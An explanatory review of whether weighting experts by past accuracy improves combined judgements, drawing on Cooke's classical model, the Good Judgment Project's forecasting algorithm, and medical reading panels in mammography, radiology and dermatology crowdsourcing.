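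Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, applied the same technique to 40 studies. The model's score dropped considerably, and its advantage over equal weights was no longer significant. Both methods did better than the best expert alone.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's figures and found them correct, but argued that leaving out one question is unfair to the model, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the panel's forecast for that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who predict coin tosses. One gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's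 weight rises to four fifths and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, so the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the analyst removes a head instead, the panel gives that head only a 32% chance.

The bias in this example depends on a perfectly balanced record. When a score is the sum of scores on individual questions, leaving one question out at a time gives a fair estimate on average across all possible records. The classical model's accuracy score isn't a sum of this kind, so Clemen's test may have been biased, but we can't tell by how much from the coin example.

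Later tests held back more questions at a time. Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 questions, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke preferred to use 80% of the questions to set the weights, because smaller sets made the weights unstable, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended their test to 49 studies. Many studies appear in more than one of these tests:

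| Test | Questions held back | Model beats equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 runs |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | One at a time | No significant difference (40 studies) |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

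If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins out of 49 would be one in five million. But the gains were much smaller out of sample, where the typical ratio between the two scores in the 33 studies was 1.4, compared with 3.4 in-sample.

The gain also came entirely from information, meaning that the model gave narrower ranges. Those ranges were right somewhat less often. In the 49 studies, the average accuracy score on the held-back questions was 0.43 for the model and 0.54 for equal weights. A client who mainly fears being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights.

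These tests are also too short to penalize overconfidence enough. A study with ten questions leaves only two for the test. If an analyst takes forecasts whose ranges are exactly right and halves every range, 41% of answers will fall outside the ranges instead of 10%, assuming errors follow a bell curve. On two questions, the average accuracy score drops from about 0.56 to 0.32, but the information score can double, so the overconfident version wins. On ten questions it would usually lose, because the expected four misses bring the accuracy score down to 0.1 or less. Colson and Cooke reply, correctly, that a short test weakens the accuracy score equally for both methods, but the method with narrower ranges gains more from this.

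*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports a separate comparison, in which 58 participants in eight groups answered 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's combined forecast scored 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 or 0.60 with two optimised versions of the classical model. Again the gain came from information, while the typical accuracy score was 0.36 either way. The comparison was in-sample, so even this modest improvement probably overstates the model's advantage.

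For clients who only want a best guess, weighting the experts matters less than how the analyst combines their answers. Cooke and colleagues compared several methods on 570 known-answer questions. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their combined distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as doing so with performance weights. When the analyst combined whole distributions, performance weighting therefore reduced the typical error by only about 12%, and this result too came from the questions used to set the weights.

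### Are the differences between experts real?

Weighting some experts more heavily would be pointless if they had scored well only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each question among its members, so that each scrambled "expert" was a mixture of several real ones. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the scrambled ones.

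In 20 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was above that of 95% of its scrambled versions. Chance alone would produce this result in two or three. Scrambling lowers the average because it breaks up the consistently good records and spreads their answers among the poor ones. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have no real differences between experts.

This is strong evidence that experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty, at least from one test question to another. But the formulas for estimated weights show that equal weights can still perform better when assessors differ, if the differences are small or the records short. So Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that equal weights must be inferior doesn't follow.

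Experts answer so few of these questions that their individual weights are very unstable. A 2018 ice-sheet study had 20 experts and 16 known-answer questions. Cooke and colleagues computed weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights. Shrinking the weights towards equality would reduce these swings, whereas optimising the cut-off makes them larger.

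The model works best when a panel includes a very accurate expert. In the 49 studies, when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, the model typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights on held-back questions, compared with 1.2 times when it was below 0.5. The number of experts and questions made less difference.

### Does skill on the test carry over?

No way of splitting up the test questions can show whether experts who do well on them will also do well on the real questions, which may be harder, further in the future or about something nobody has measured. How well the test identifies the experts worth following therefore depends heavily on how closely its questions resemble the real ones.

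Hanea and Nane rank test questions by subject and timing. The best ask for predictions in the same subject as the real question. If the real question concerns vaccination in 2030, for example, a test question could ask for the vaccination figures in an official report due out next month. Past figures from the same subject, or predictions from a neighbouring one, are acceptable. Past figures from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Sometimes analysts have to use a neighbouring subject. One study concerned a parasite in a species of oyster it had not been known to infect. There were no data on that combination, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

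The form of the question matters too. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which people who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. They recommend test questions that have exactly the same format as the real ones and require reasoning under uncertainty rather than memory. For workshops lasting a day or more, they recommend at least 15 questions instead of the eight to ten that Cooke originally recommended. No one knows how distant a test question can be from the real ones before it stops being useful, and Hemming and colleagues call for research on this.

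Evidence from AI systems suggests that reliability can depend heavily on the subject. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke-style weights to panels of language models, using test questions to estimate how reliable each model was in each subject. A single weight per model worked well when the model's reliability was similar across subjects, but separate weights for each subject were more useful when it varied. More test questions made the subject-level estimates steadier. Cooke-style weighting gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it was not the best on every measure.

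### Costs and cheaper alternatives

Good test questions are hard to write. The analyst needs reliable answers that the experts don't already know. Hanea and Nane advise having a couple of specialists help write the questions, but those specialists then can't serve on the panel. Although scientists monitor the Great Barrier Reef closely, Hemming and colleagues struggled to find enough questions about it whose answers would be known within three to six months. Experts working remotely may look up the answers to questions about the past. Cooke and colleagues also cite the cost of individual interviews, and say the greatest hurdle is finding analysts who understand the statistics well enough to explain them to clients.

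Lin and Cheng doubted whether the benefits justify this effort. That probably depends on the decision. A modest improvement in a forecast may justify the effort when a valuable fishery is at stake, but not for a routine assessment. Test questions are also useful even if the organiser weights everyone equally, because they show whether the panel's ranges are too narrow to trust.

Organisers could avoid the expense of test questions by asking experts to rate one another, but such ratings seem to follow status. In three workshops studied in *Expert Status and Performance*, experts' ratings by their colleagues correlated at about 0.5 with their years of experience and at between 0.68 and 0.85 with their self-ratings. Experts' opinions of each other therefore add little to what an organiser could learn from their CVs and self-ratings.

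In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming and colleagues found that a few individuals in the reef project outperformed their group's average, but that experience, recommendations and self-ratings could not identify them in advance. Among the 76 participants whose first-round answers they examined, performance did not clearly differ by age, title, employer or whether another participant had recommended them. There was some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or technical report gave better-calibrated ranges, by the equivalent of about two questions in 13. If test questions are too expensive, the researchers recommend averaging the whole group rather than picking the expert with the best credentials.

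## Does a good forecasting record earn extra weight?

Forecasters can build a record on the real questions instead of test questions. The largest trial of such records began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had five university-based groups compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Over four seasons of about nine months each, its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012, and could revise them until the question closed. Every day, each group submitted one combined forecast per question.

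### How the project combined forecasts

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm the project used in its last season. The algorithm first discarded old forecasts on each question. It kept about the most recent 20% from ordinary forecasters working in teams, and the most recent 73% from teams of *superforecasters*, the project's name for people who had finished a season in the top 2% of their group.

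It then weighted the remaining forecasts, mainly by each person's past Brier scores. Frequent updating, time spent on the site, and scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge counted for less. The most accurate forecaster got about 16 times the weight of the median one in the ordinary teams, and about 13 times in the superforecaster teams.

Finally, the algorithm pushed the weighted average p towards 0 or 1, a step called *extremizing*, with the formula

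pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a was 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. With a = 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%. The reason for doing this is that forecasters often know different things. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and three people each hold a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who had all three pieces should say 93%, but the average of the three forecasts is still 70%. People who already share their evidence need less of a push, which may be why the superforecaster teams had the lower setting.

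AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* mentions an expert who thought extremizing's success in the tournament was a fluke, because it should usually bring small gains but occasionally large losses. A result from Atanasov and colleagues counts against this. They took prices from a prediction market, where superforecasters traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, and extremized them by an amount that had suited the previous season. The market's Brier score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, although the test came from the same tournament, with the same kinds of question.

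### What did the weights add?

The project beat the plain average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%, according to AI Impacts, which takes the figure from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Weighting accounts for only part of that gain. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) also credits training, teams, prediction markets and moving the best people into elite teams.

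The last season allows a rough separation. The project scored forecasts by adding the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its Brier scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those in the earlier examples. On 136 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found:

| Crowd | Plain average | Full algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 430 ordinary forecasters in teams | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| 139 superforecasters in teams | 0.166 | 0.156 |

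The algorithm reduced the score by 11% for the ordinary crowd and 6% for the superforecasters. Those gains also reflect dropping old forecasts and extremizing, so weighting alone probably added less. Replacing the ordinary crowd with superforecasters reduced the plain average's score by 27%. Even two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 members in all, had an average score of 0.176, better than the full algorithm applied to 430 ordinary people.

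However, besides selecting its superforecasters, the project gave them a title, invited them to workshops and let them work together. In the second year they made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Teamwork can't explain all of their advantage, though, because they also scored 20% better than ordinary traders in the prediction markets, where everyone traded alone.

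The evidence on training and teams is stronger, because the project assigned ordinary forecasters to these conditions largely at random. Mellers and colleagues report individual scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life. In the second year, among people working alone, the untrained averaged 0.39 and those who took a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning averaged 0.36. Untrained team members averaged 0.32, trained team members 0.28, and superforecasters 0.19. Averaging a crowd's forecasts removes some of the same errors that training and discussion do, so these individual gains can't simply be added to those from the algorithm.

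Whether prediction markets or polls forecast better can still depend on how the poll forecasts are combined. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared markets with polls, in which people state probabilities directly, using more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. Market prices beat the simple average of the polls in both seasons. When the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result, team polls beat the markets. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison excluded superforecasters, so selecting elite forecasters doesn't explain the polls' advantage.

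A later tournament comes closer to isolating the effect of weighting. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, held in 2018 and 2019, asked research groups to combine human judgement with machine models. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) took one group's human forecasts, ranked people by predicted skill, used the ranks as weights, and tested the result on later questions. In the first season, weights from past performance lowered the Brier score on 64 test questions from 0.271 for the unweighted crowd to between 0.238 and 0.251, depending on how the researchers measured skill, an improvement of 7% to 12%. In the second season, they lowered the score on 98 test questions from 0.339 to about 0.324, an improvement of about 5%.

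Himmelstein and colleagues report overwhelming statistical significance for these gains, but they treated each day's score as an independent observation. A crowd's forecast on Tuesday is usually close to its forecast on Monday, so tens of thousands of daily scores on 64 questions provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. More reassuringly, the gain appeared in both seasons, first with unpaid volunteers and then with paid online workers.

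### How stable is forecasting skill?

A forecaster's past accuracy deserves extra weight only if it tends to continue. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people over two years and found that skill was surprisingly consistent. This counts against the view of some sceptics that success at predicting politics was mostly luck, in which case one year's best forecasters would be ordinary the next.

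AI Impacts, again citing Tetlock's book, gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 across the project's forecasters. If scores are equally spread out in both years, an organiser should expect a forecaster to keep about 65% of their lead over the average. Atanasov and colleagues found lower correlations, 0.37 and 0.44, between the rankings of people who stayed in ordinary polls for two consecutive seasons. These figures exclude anyone promoted to superforecaster, and removing the best performers tends to lower a correlation. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the correlation between the two halves of a season was 0.36 to 0.40 for the volunteers and 0.54 to 0.66 for the paid workers. The volunteers answered about 14 questions each and the paid workers about 55, so longer records may explain much of the difference.

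Market earnings are a noisier record. The season-to-season correlations for ordinary traders were only 0.25 and 0.18, probably because one large bet can decide a trader's earnings for the season. But the top traders did as well as the top poll forecasters when the project moved both into superforecaster polls.

About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, as a group, they did not regress to the mean for two years in a row. Luck may still have played a part in their selection. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, people chosen for extreme scores should lose some of their lead, and working in elite teams likely improved their forecasts enough to hide the loss.

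An organiser may need only a short record to predict forecasters' accuracy. Himmelstein and colleagues tested their forecasters' reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before the tournament. They then checked how well these tests, and the forecasters' performance so far, predicted accuracy on later questions. The tests were useful at first, but once 20 questions had resolved, past performance was the better predictor in both seasons. In the second season, the average person had made only nine forecasts by then.

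"Past performance" here included both how active and how accurate people had been. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts someone had made was the best single predictor until about 40 questions had resolved, after which accuracy predicted better. Among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts per session and so differed less in effort, accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

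A fair record also has to allow for timing. Forecasting gets easier as a question's closing date approaches, so someone who always answers late will look more skilled than someone who answers early. In the first season, after 80 questions, a model that adjusted for timing and difficulty explained 57% of the differences in later accuracy between forecasters, compared with 34% for a simpler measure. Yet the adjustment mattered much less for the combined forecast. Weights from the simpler measure gave the crowd a worse score than the adjusted weights in the first season (0.251 compared with 0.238), but did just as well in the second.

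### Weighting people by what they add

David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed scoring forecasters by how much worse the group does without them, to reward those who add something the others lack. The organiser computes the group's score on each past question with and without a given person, and the average difference is that person's *contribution*. People with a positive contribution are weighted in proportion to it, and everyone else gets a weight of zero.

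Suppose Gita and Hugo both give a first event a 90% chance and a second event a 40% chance. Ines says 30% and 80%. Both events happen. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, Gita and Hugo each average 0.185, and Ines does worst with 0.265. The plain averages of all three forecasts are 70% for the first event and 53% for the second, and these forecasts score 0.154.

| Person removed | Score of the other two | Contribution | Weight |
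|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.160 | 0.006 | 14% |
| Hugo | 0.160 | 0.006 | 14% |
| Ines | 0.185 | 0.031 | 72% |

Ines gets the most weight because Gita and Hugo duplicate each other, and Ines was right where they were wrong. But 72% is far too much. With these weights the panel would have scored 0.190 on the same two questions, worse than the plain average, and the best share for Ines would have been about 35%. A contribution measures how much the group would lose by dropping someone, not how much it would gain by giving them more weight. This is less of a problem in a large crowd, where one person is unlikely to get such a large share.

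Contribution weighting did well on the Good Judgment Project's data. In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues use a scale on which a perfect forecast scores 100 and a forecast of 50% scores 75. For untrained people working alone in 2012–13, the plain average scored 88.0, weights from individual past scores 90.7, and contribution weights 94.1. Contribution weights removed about half of the plain average's error. The gains were smaller the following year, especially in teams. One set of teams scored 95.3 with a plain average, 95.7 with weights from past scores and 95.8 with contribution weights. Weighting probably matters less in teams because teammates share information, so each has less to add.

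The same reasoning applies to a pool that mixes people with machines. Suppose a crowd's errors have a variance of 1, a machine's have a variance of 1.5, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The best combination gives the machine about 30% of the weight and reduces the expected squared error by 12% compared with the crowd alone, even though the machine is the worse forecaster. If the correlation is above about 0.82, the machine should get no positive weight. An organiser couldn't tell these cases apart from the machine's own record alone.

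### Why the plain average is hard to beat

Economists had tried weighting forecasts by past accuracy long before these tournaments. In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger showed that a combination of two forecasts of airline passenger numbers could be more accurate than either one, and proposed setting the weights from past errors. Many researchers then developed more elaborate weights, but Clemen found in a 1989 review of their work that the simple average often did as well or better. James Stock and Mark Watson later named this the forecast combination puzzle.

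Sampling error in the weights explains much of the puzzle. Economic forecasters also tend to use similar data and methods, so the best possible weights may be close to equal. In addition, a model that did well in one decade can do badly in the next. The tournaments were better suited to weighting because their volunteers varied widely in skill and effort, and a season had more than a hundred questions to tell them apart. Weighting helped less where forecasters were more alike, as among the superforecasters.

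Selecting a small crowd gives up the benefit of averaging more forecasts, but that benefit can be small. If everyone's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten equally good forecasters is as accurate as averaging 1.82 independent ones, and averaging 400 is as accurate as averaging 1.995. Going from ten people to 400 therefore reduces the expected squared error by only about 9%. Ten people whose individual errors have a variance more than about 9% lower would beat the 400, provided that their errors are no more correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, going from ten to 400 would reduce the expected squared error by about 46%, and the selected ten would have to be much better forecasters to make up for it.

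Small groups of top forecasters have not always beaten the full crowd in practice. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, ranks its users by a reputation score. On its yes-or-no questions, the median forecast of the top 5 to 30 users has never clearly beaten the median of all forecasters, and has done worse on questions with at least 100 forecasters. Unlike the superforecasters, these users weren't working together, and some of their forecasts may have been out of date while the larger crowd kept updating. The reputation score may also be a poor measure of skill, since it partly reflects how much people take part.

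### How forecasting platforms count their users

Metaculus has used two rules for combining forecasts. Its Community Prediction is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight but ignores track records. Its Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with better records and then extremizes the result. The Metaculus Prediction has usually been more accurate, perhaps because it favours good forecasters without discarding everyone else. But the median is easy for visitors to understand, it counts a newcomer's forecast fully at once, and a few careless users can't move it far.

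Prediction markets weight people by record without a formula. In the project's markets, each trader began with $10,000 in play money. Those who bet well had more to bet next time, so they could move prices further. One kind of market used an automated trader that was always ready to buy or sell. If a contract started at $50 (a 50% chance), buying 100 shares cost about $5,500 and raised the price to $59.87. A trader's influence depended on their wealth and on how much of it they would risk on one question.

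A market's implicit weights are probably noisier than weights computed from many Brier scores, because earnings depend so much on luck. Any extra noise did little harm to accuracy in the project's last season, when team polls with the full algorithm scored only slightly better than markets of this kind. That difference could easily have been chance.

### Waiting for questions to resolve

The main practical problem with weighting forecasters by outcomes is the delay. Half of the project's questions stayed open for more than 82 days and a quarter for more than 153, so an organiser may be well into a season before the weights are very useful.

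Early results can also mislead, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline resolves early only if the answer is yes. Suppose ten questions ask whether something will happen by December. By June, two of the events have happened and the other eight questions are still open. Someone who said 80% to everything has a Brier score of 0.04 so far (from 0 to 1, where lower is better), while someone who said 20% to everything has 0.64. If nothing else happens by December, their final scores are 0.52 and 0.16, so weights set in June would have favoured the wrong person. The organiser can avoid this by scoring all questions with the same deadline together, though this means waiting longer.

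Meanwhile, the organiser can use other signs of skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed dozens of them. Test scores were only weakly related to accuracy, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Behaviour was often more informative. People who updated often made smaller errors, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.49 in two analyses of the project's data, and people who changed their forecasts in large jumps made larger errors. These behavioural signs work best while forecasters don't know they are being used, since anyone can make frequent small changes just to look skilled.

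Another substitute is a *proxy score*, which measures how far a forecaster is from the crowd's current consensus. When forecasters were compared in pairs using proxy scores from 30 questions, the one with the better score was later more accurate about 65% of the time. In a separate study of 175 forecasters, proxy scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best, so they are more suitable for reducing the weight of careless forecasters than for choosing an elite group.

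Questions about the distant future may not resolve in time to give forecasters a direct record. AI Impacts cites Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. A short-term record does give some indication of longer-term accuracy. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, the correlation between short-term and long-term performance was 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for the ability to tell events that happened from those that didn't. Tetlock has also suggested replacing a vague long-range question with a cluster of precise, shorter-range ones that bear on it. Forecasters could then build a record on the shorter-range questions, but the organiser would again have to judge how closely those relate to the original one.

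## Do medical second opinions gain from weighting the better readers?

Weighting requires more than one judgement of the same case and, later, outcomes to score them against, and breast screening provides both. In many European programmes, two trained readers examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which is called *double reading*. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If she has a biopsy, it shows whether the recall was right. If the readers clear her and she develops cancer before her next screening, they may have missed it, though some of these *interval cancers* develop after the mammogram.

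### How two readers settle a disagreement

When the readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman on one reader's recommendation. Others ask the two readers to discuss the case and reach a consensus, or send it to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a small panel decides.

None of these rules depends on how well the readers have done before. When either reader can have the woman recalled, a "yes" outweighs a "no", whichever reader gives it. Arbitration gives one person or panel the final say, but the English programme chose arbitrators by their credentials. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) opened the role to radiographers with "the appropriate skills and experience".

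British and Dutch breast screening programmes measure individual readers' performance, but they use the results for quality control. In *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, the Royal College of Radiologists asks services to count the cancers that only one reader spotted. It recommends feedback, and retraining where a reader's results are worrying.

Weighting would achieve little in a panel of two. If one reader's vote counts for more, that reader wins every disagreement, so the other's reading never changes the result. A record of readers' past accuracy would be more useful for choosing the arbitrator who settles their disagreements.

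Readers differ in skill. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) followed 106,093 screenings in the Netherlands, where eight radiologists worked in changing pairs. Reading alone, they would have caught 63.9% of the cancers found within about two years. The best radiologist would have caught 75.0% and the worst 51.5%, a wider spread than chance would normally produce. Two specialists in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

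It would still be hard to turn these figures into weights. The radiologists who caught more cancers also tended to refer more women (correlation 0.75), so a weight based on cancers found would partly reward a readiness to refer. Cancers are also so rare that the average radiologist's record as a single reader over three and a half years covered about 13,000 mammograms but only about 96 cancers, which leaves a standard error of about 5 percentage points on the share caught. Experience could not replace such a record as a basis for weights, because it had almost no correlation with the rate at which radiologists found cancers.

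Double reading with consensus raised the share of cancers caught to 68.6%. Referring every woman whom either radiologist flagged would have found one more cancer but required 25 more referrals. Adding readers would have made a bigger difference. If the programme had referred everyone flagged by one radiologist and a pair of radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, it would have caught 75.2% of cancers but referred 1.96% of women instead of 1.36%.

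### Votes among many radiologists

Weights can make more difference in larger panels. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists to simulate panels of up to 15. They compared a majority vote with a *quorum* rule, which recalls a woman if the share of readers in favour reaches a set threshold. They put the threshold halfway between the share of cancers the panel's members caught and the share of healthy women they wrongly recalled. For the average radiologist these were 76.2% and 33.6%, which would put the threshold at about 55%, so a panel of 15 would need 9 votes for a recall instead of the 8 that make a majority. A third rule, the *weighted quorum*, also gave each radiologist a log-odds weight based on their accuracy. The researchers set the thresholds and weights on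 half of the mammograms and tested them on the other half.

All three rules caught more cancers than the average radiologist and recalled fewer healthy women. On average they also beat the best radiologist in the panel. Using the unweighted quorum rule, a panel of five could adjust its threshold to catch 86.1% of cancers while wrongly recalling about as many women as a single reader, or to cut wrong recalls to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers. Adding weights made the panels only slightly more accurate.

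One reason may be that each radiologist had read only about 83 of the mammograms used to set the weights. A radiologist with a true accuracy of 0.7 should get a weight of 0.85, but with so few readings could easily get 0.62 or 1.10.

Shared errors also limited how much any rule for combining the radiologists' readings could help. If the radiologists had all been average and their mistakes unrelated, a majority of five would have caught 91% of cancers and wrongly recalled only 21% of healthy women. The real panels could improve only one of these rates at a time, and by less, probably because some cancers are hard for every radiologist to see and some healthy breasts look suspicious to most of them. Real screening also differs from this test. The Dutch radiologists wrongly referred less than 1% of healthy women, so thresholds and weights from the American test set wouldn't suit their programme.

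### When the best reader should decide alone

A panel doesn't always beat its best member. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) used two sets of lower-back images. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists each examined 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed a serious abnormality such as a fracture or tumour, and 14 readers each examined 100 MRI scans. For every possible panel of three, the researchers used 70% of the images to identify the best reader, then compared that reader with the panel's majority vote on the remaining 30%.

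The study measured skill by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect reader scores 1 and a reader who guesses scores 0. The majority vote did better than the best reader when the average difference in score between pairs of readers was below about 0.17, and the best reader did better when it was larger. For example, if one reader scores 0.8 and the other two score 0.6, the average difference is 0.13 and the panel should vote. If the other two score 0.5, the average difference is 0.20 and the best reader should decide.

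With one weight for each reader, a panel of three has no option between these two. The exact threshold is uncertain because all 286 panels in the X-ray study came from the same 13 people. It would also change with the readers' general skill and how often they make the same errors.

### What a crowd of app users gained from weighting

Weighting can help more when assessors range from beginners to near-experts. Hasan and colleagues studied such a group, 315 users of an app owned by Centaur Labs. Many were medical students, but almost two thirds had no experience of dermatology. They spent up to 14 days sorting pictures of skin lesions into seven types.

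Three quarters of the pictures had known answers. The company used these to train and score users, who saw the correct answer after each one but couldn't tell in advance which pictures counted. Each day the company paid prizes of $1 to $40 to the ten users with the best scores among those who had judged at least 100 pictures. The prizes totaled $1,750.

The researchers then combined the users' judgements of 1,511 other pictures, most of which had 23 or 24 votes. The average user got 43% of these right, while dermatologists average about 75%. Eight randomly chosen votes per picture were enough to match a dermatologist. With all the votes, the results were:

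| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy on known-answer questions | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Weights based on each user's pattern of mistakes | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Best-scoring user only | 78.0% | 69.0% |

Weighting users by accuracy changed the crowd's answer on about 53 pictures (3.5%), for a net gain of about 21 correct answers. The gain was small given how much the users differed in skill. One reason is that the better users also judged more pictures, so they already had more influence in a simple vote. The average user was right 43% of the time, but 58% of all votes were right.

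Weights based on each user's pattern of mistakes should have done better still, since the two most prolific users' "melanoma" verdicts, for example, deserved different weights. But with seven types of lesion, this requires estimating 42 error rates for each user. Few users had answered enough questions for that, so the researchers used group averages for those with fewer than 100 answers.

Using only the answer of the best-scoring user who had judged each picture was almost as accurate as the simple vote, but had much lower *balanced accuracy*. Balanced accuracy is the share of pictures identified correctly within each lesion type, averaged across the types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. The two measures can differ greatly because 60% of the pictures showed ordinary moles. Someone who answered "mole" every time would be right on every mole and wrong on the other six types,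 giving an accuracy of 60% but a balanced accuracy of 14%.

The best users evidently missed more of the rare lesions. The three rarest types had only 122 pictures in total. Missing another fifth of those adds 24 mistakes, which lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but balanced accuracy by 8.6. Getting 24 more moles right would restore ordinary accuracy but barely change balanced accuracy. A crowd can make up for the types that one person tends to miss. With seven possible answers, wrong votes often scatter, so the correct type can win with well under half of the votes.

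Unlike a single yes-or-no verdict, a split vote also indicates doubt. The researchers found that the simple vote would give a randomly chosen malignant or precancerous lesion a higher risk score than a benign one 93% of the time, compared with 78% for the best user alone. A cautious clinic could use the vote to examine every lesion that at least a quarter of users judged to be cancer.

Selection worked better with a few more people. The seven best users on each picture reached an accuracy of 80.3%, slightly above weighting the whole crowd. But the researchers chose seven by trying different panel sizes on the test pictures. An organiser who had to choose the size in advance should expect slightly lower accuracy, while one who weighted everyone would not need to choose a size.

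### Pooling open-ended diagnoses

Most diagnosis doesn't come with a short list of possible answers. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) pooled answers from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students solve teaching cases. Each person gave a ranked list of diagnoses. A diagnosis got one point for each list that ranked it first, half a point for each that ranked it second, a third of a point for each that ranked it third, and so on. Suppose one doctor lists embolism then pneumonia, a second lists only pneumonia, and a third lists asthma then pneumonia. Pneumonia gets two points and the others get one each, so pneumonia comes first although two of the three doctors ranked it second.

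The correct diagnosis was among the top three for 62.5% of individuals and 85.6% of groups of nine. Even pairs of doctors from other specialties did better than a single specialist in the relevant field, by 77.7% to 66.3%. The groups' results weighted each diagnosis by how likely each doctor thought it was, based on its position on their list, and not by the doctor's record. Those rankings were informative. When only the group's first choice counted, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time with rank weights and 62.3% when every listed diagnosis counted equally.

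The comparison had a flaw that favoured groups. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* that Barnett and colleagues merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not for wrong ones, so votes for the same wrong diagnosis could be split. Kurvers and colleagues used software that merged both, and found that accuracy on 1,333 of the same cases rose from 46% for individuals to 76% for groups of ten. The large gain from pooling therefore doesn't depend on the flaw.

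*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a group without records of its members' accuracy should defer to its most experienced or most confident member. It simulated groups of British family doctors, using diagnoses from 260 who had worked through nine written cases and 30 who had examined actors playing patients. Choosing the most common diagnosis did best. Following the most confident doctor helped little, and following the most experienced one generally lowered accuracy. Arbitration in breast screening is a different task, but this result and the Dutch one are reasons to check arbitrators' results instead of relying on their years of service.

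### How much say does an AI reader get?

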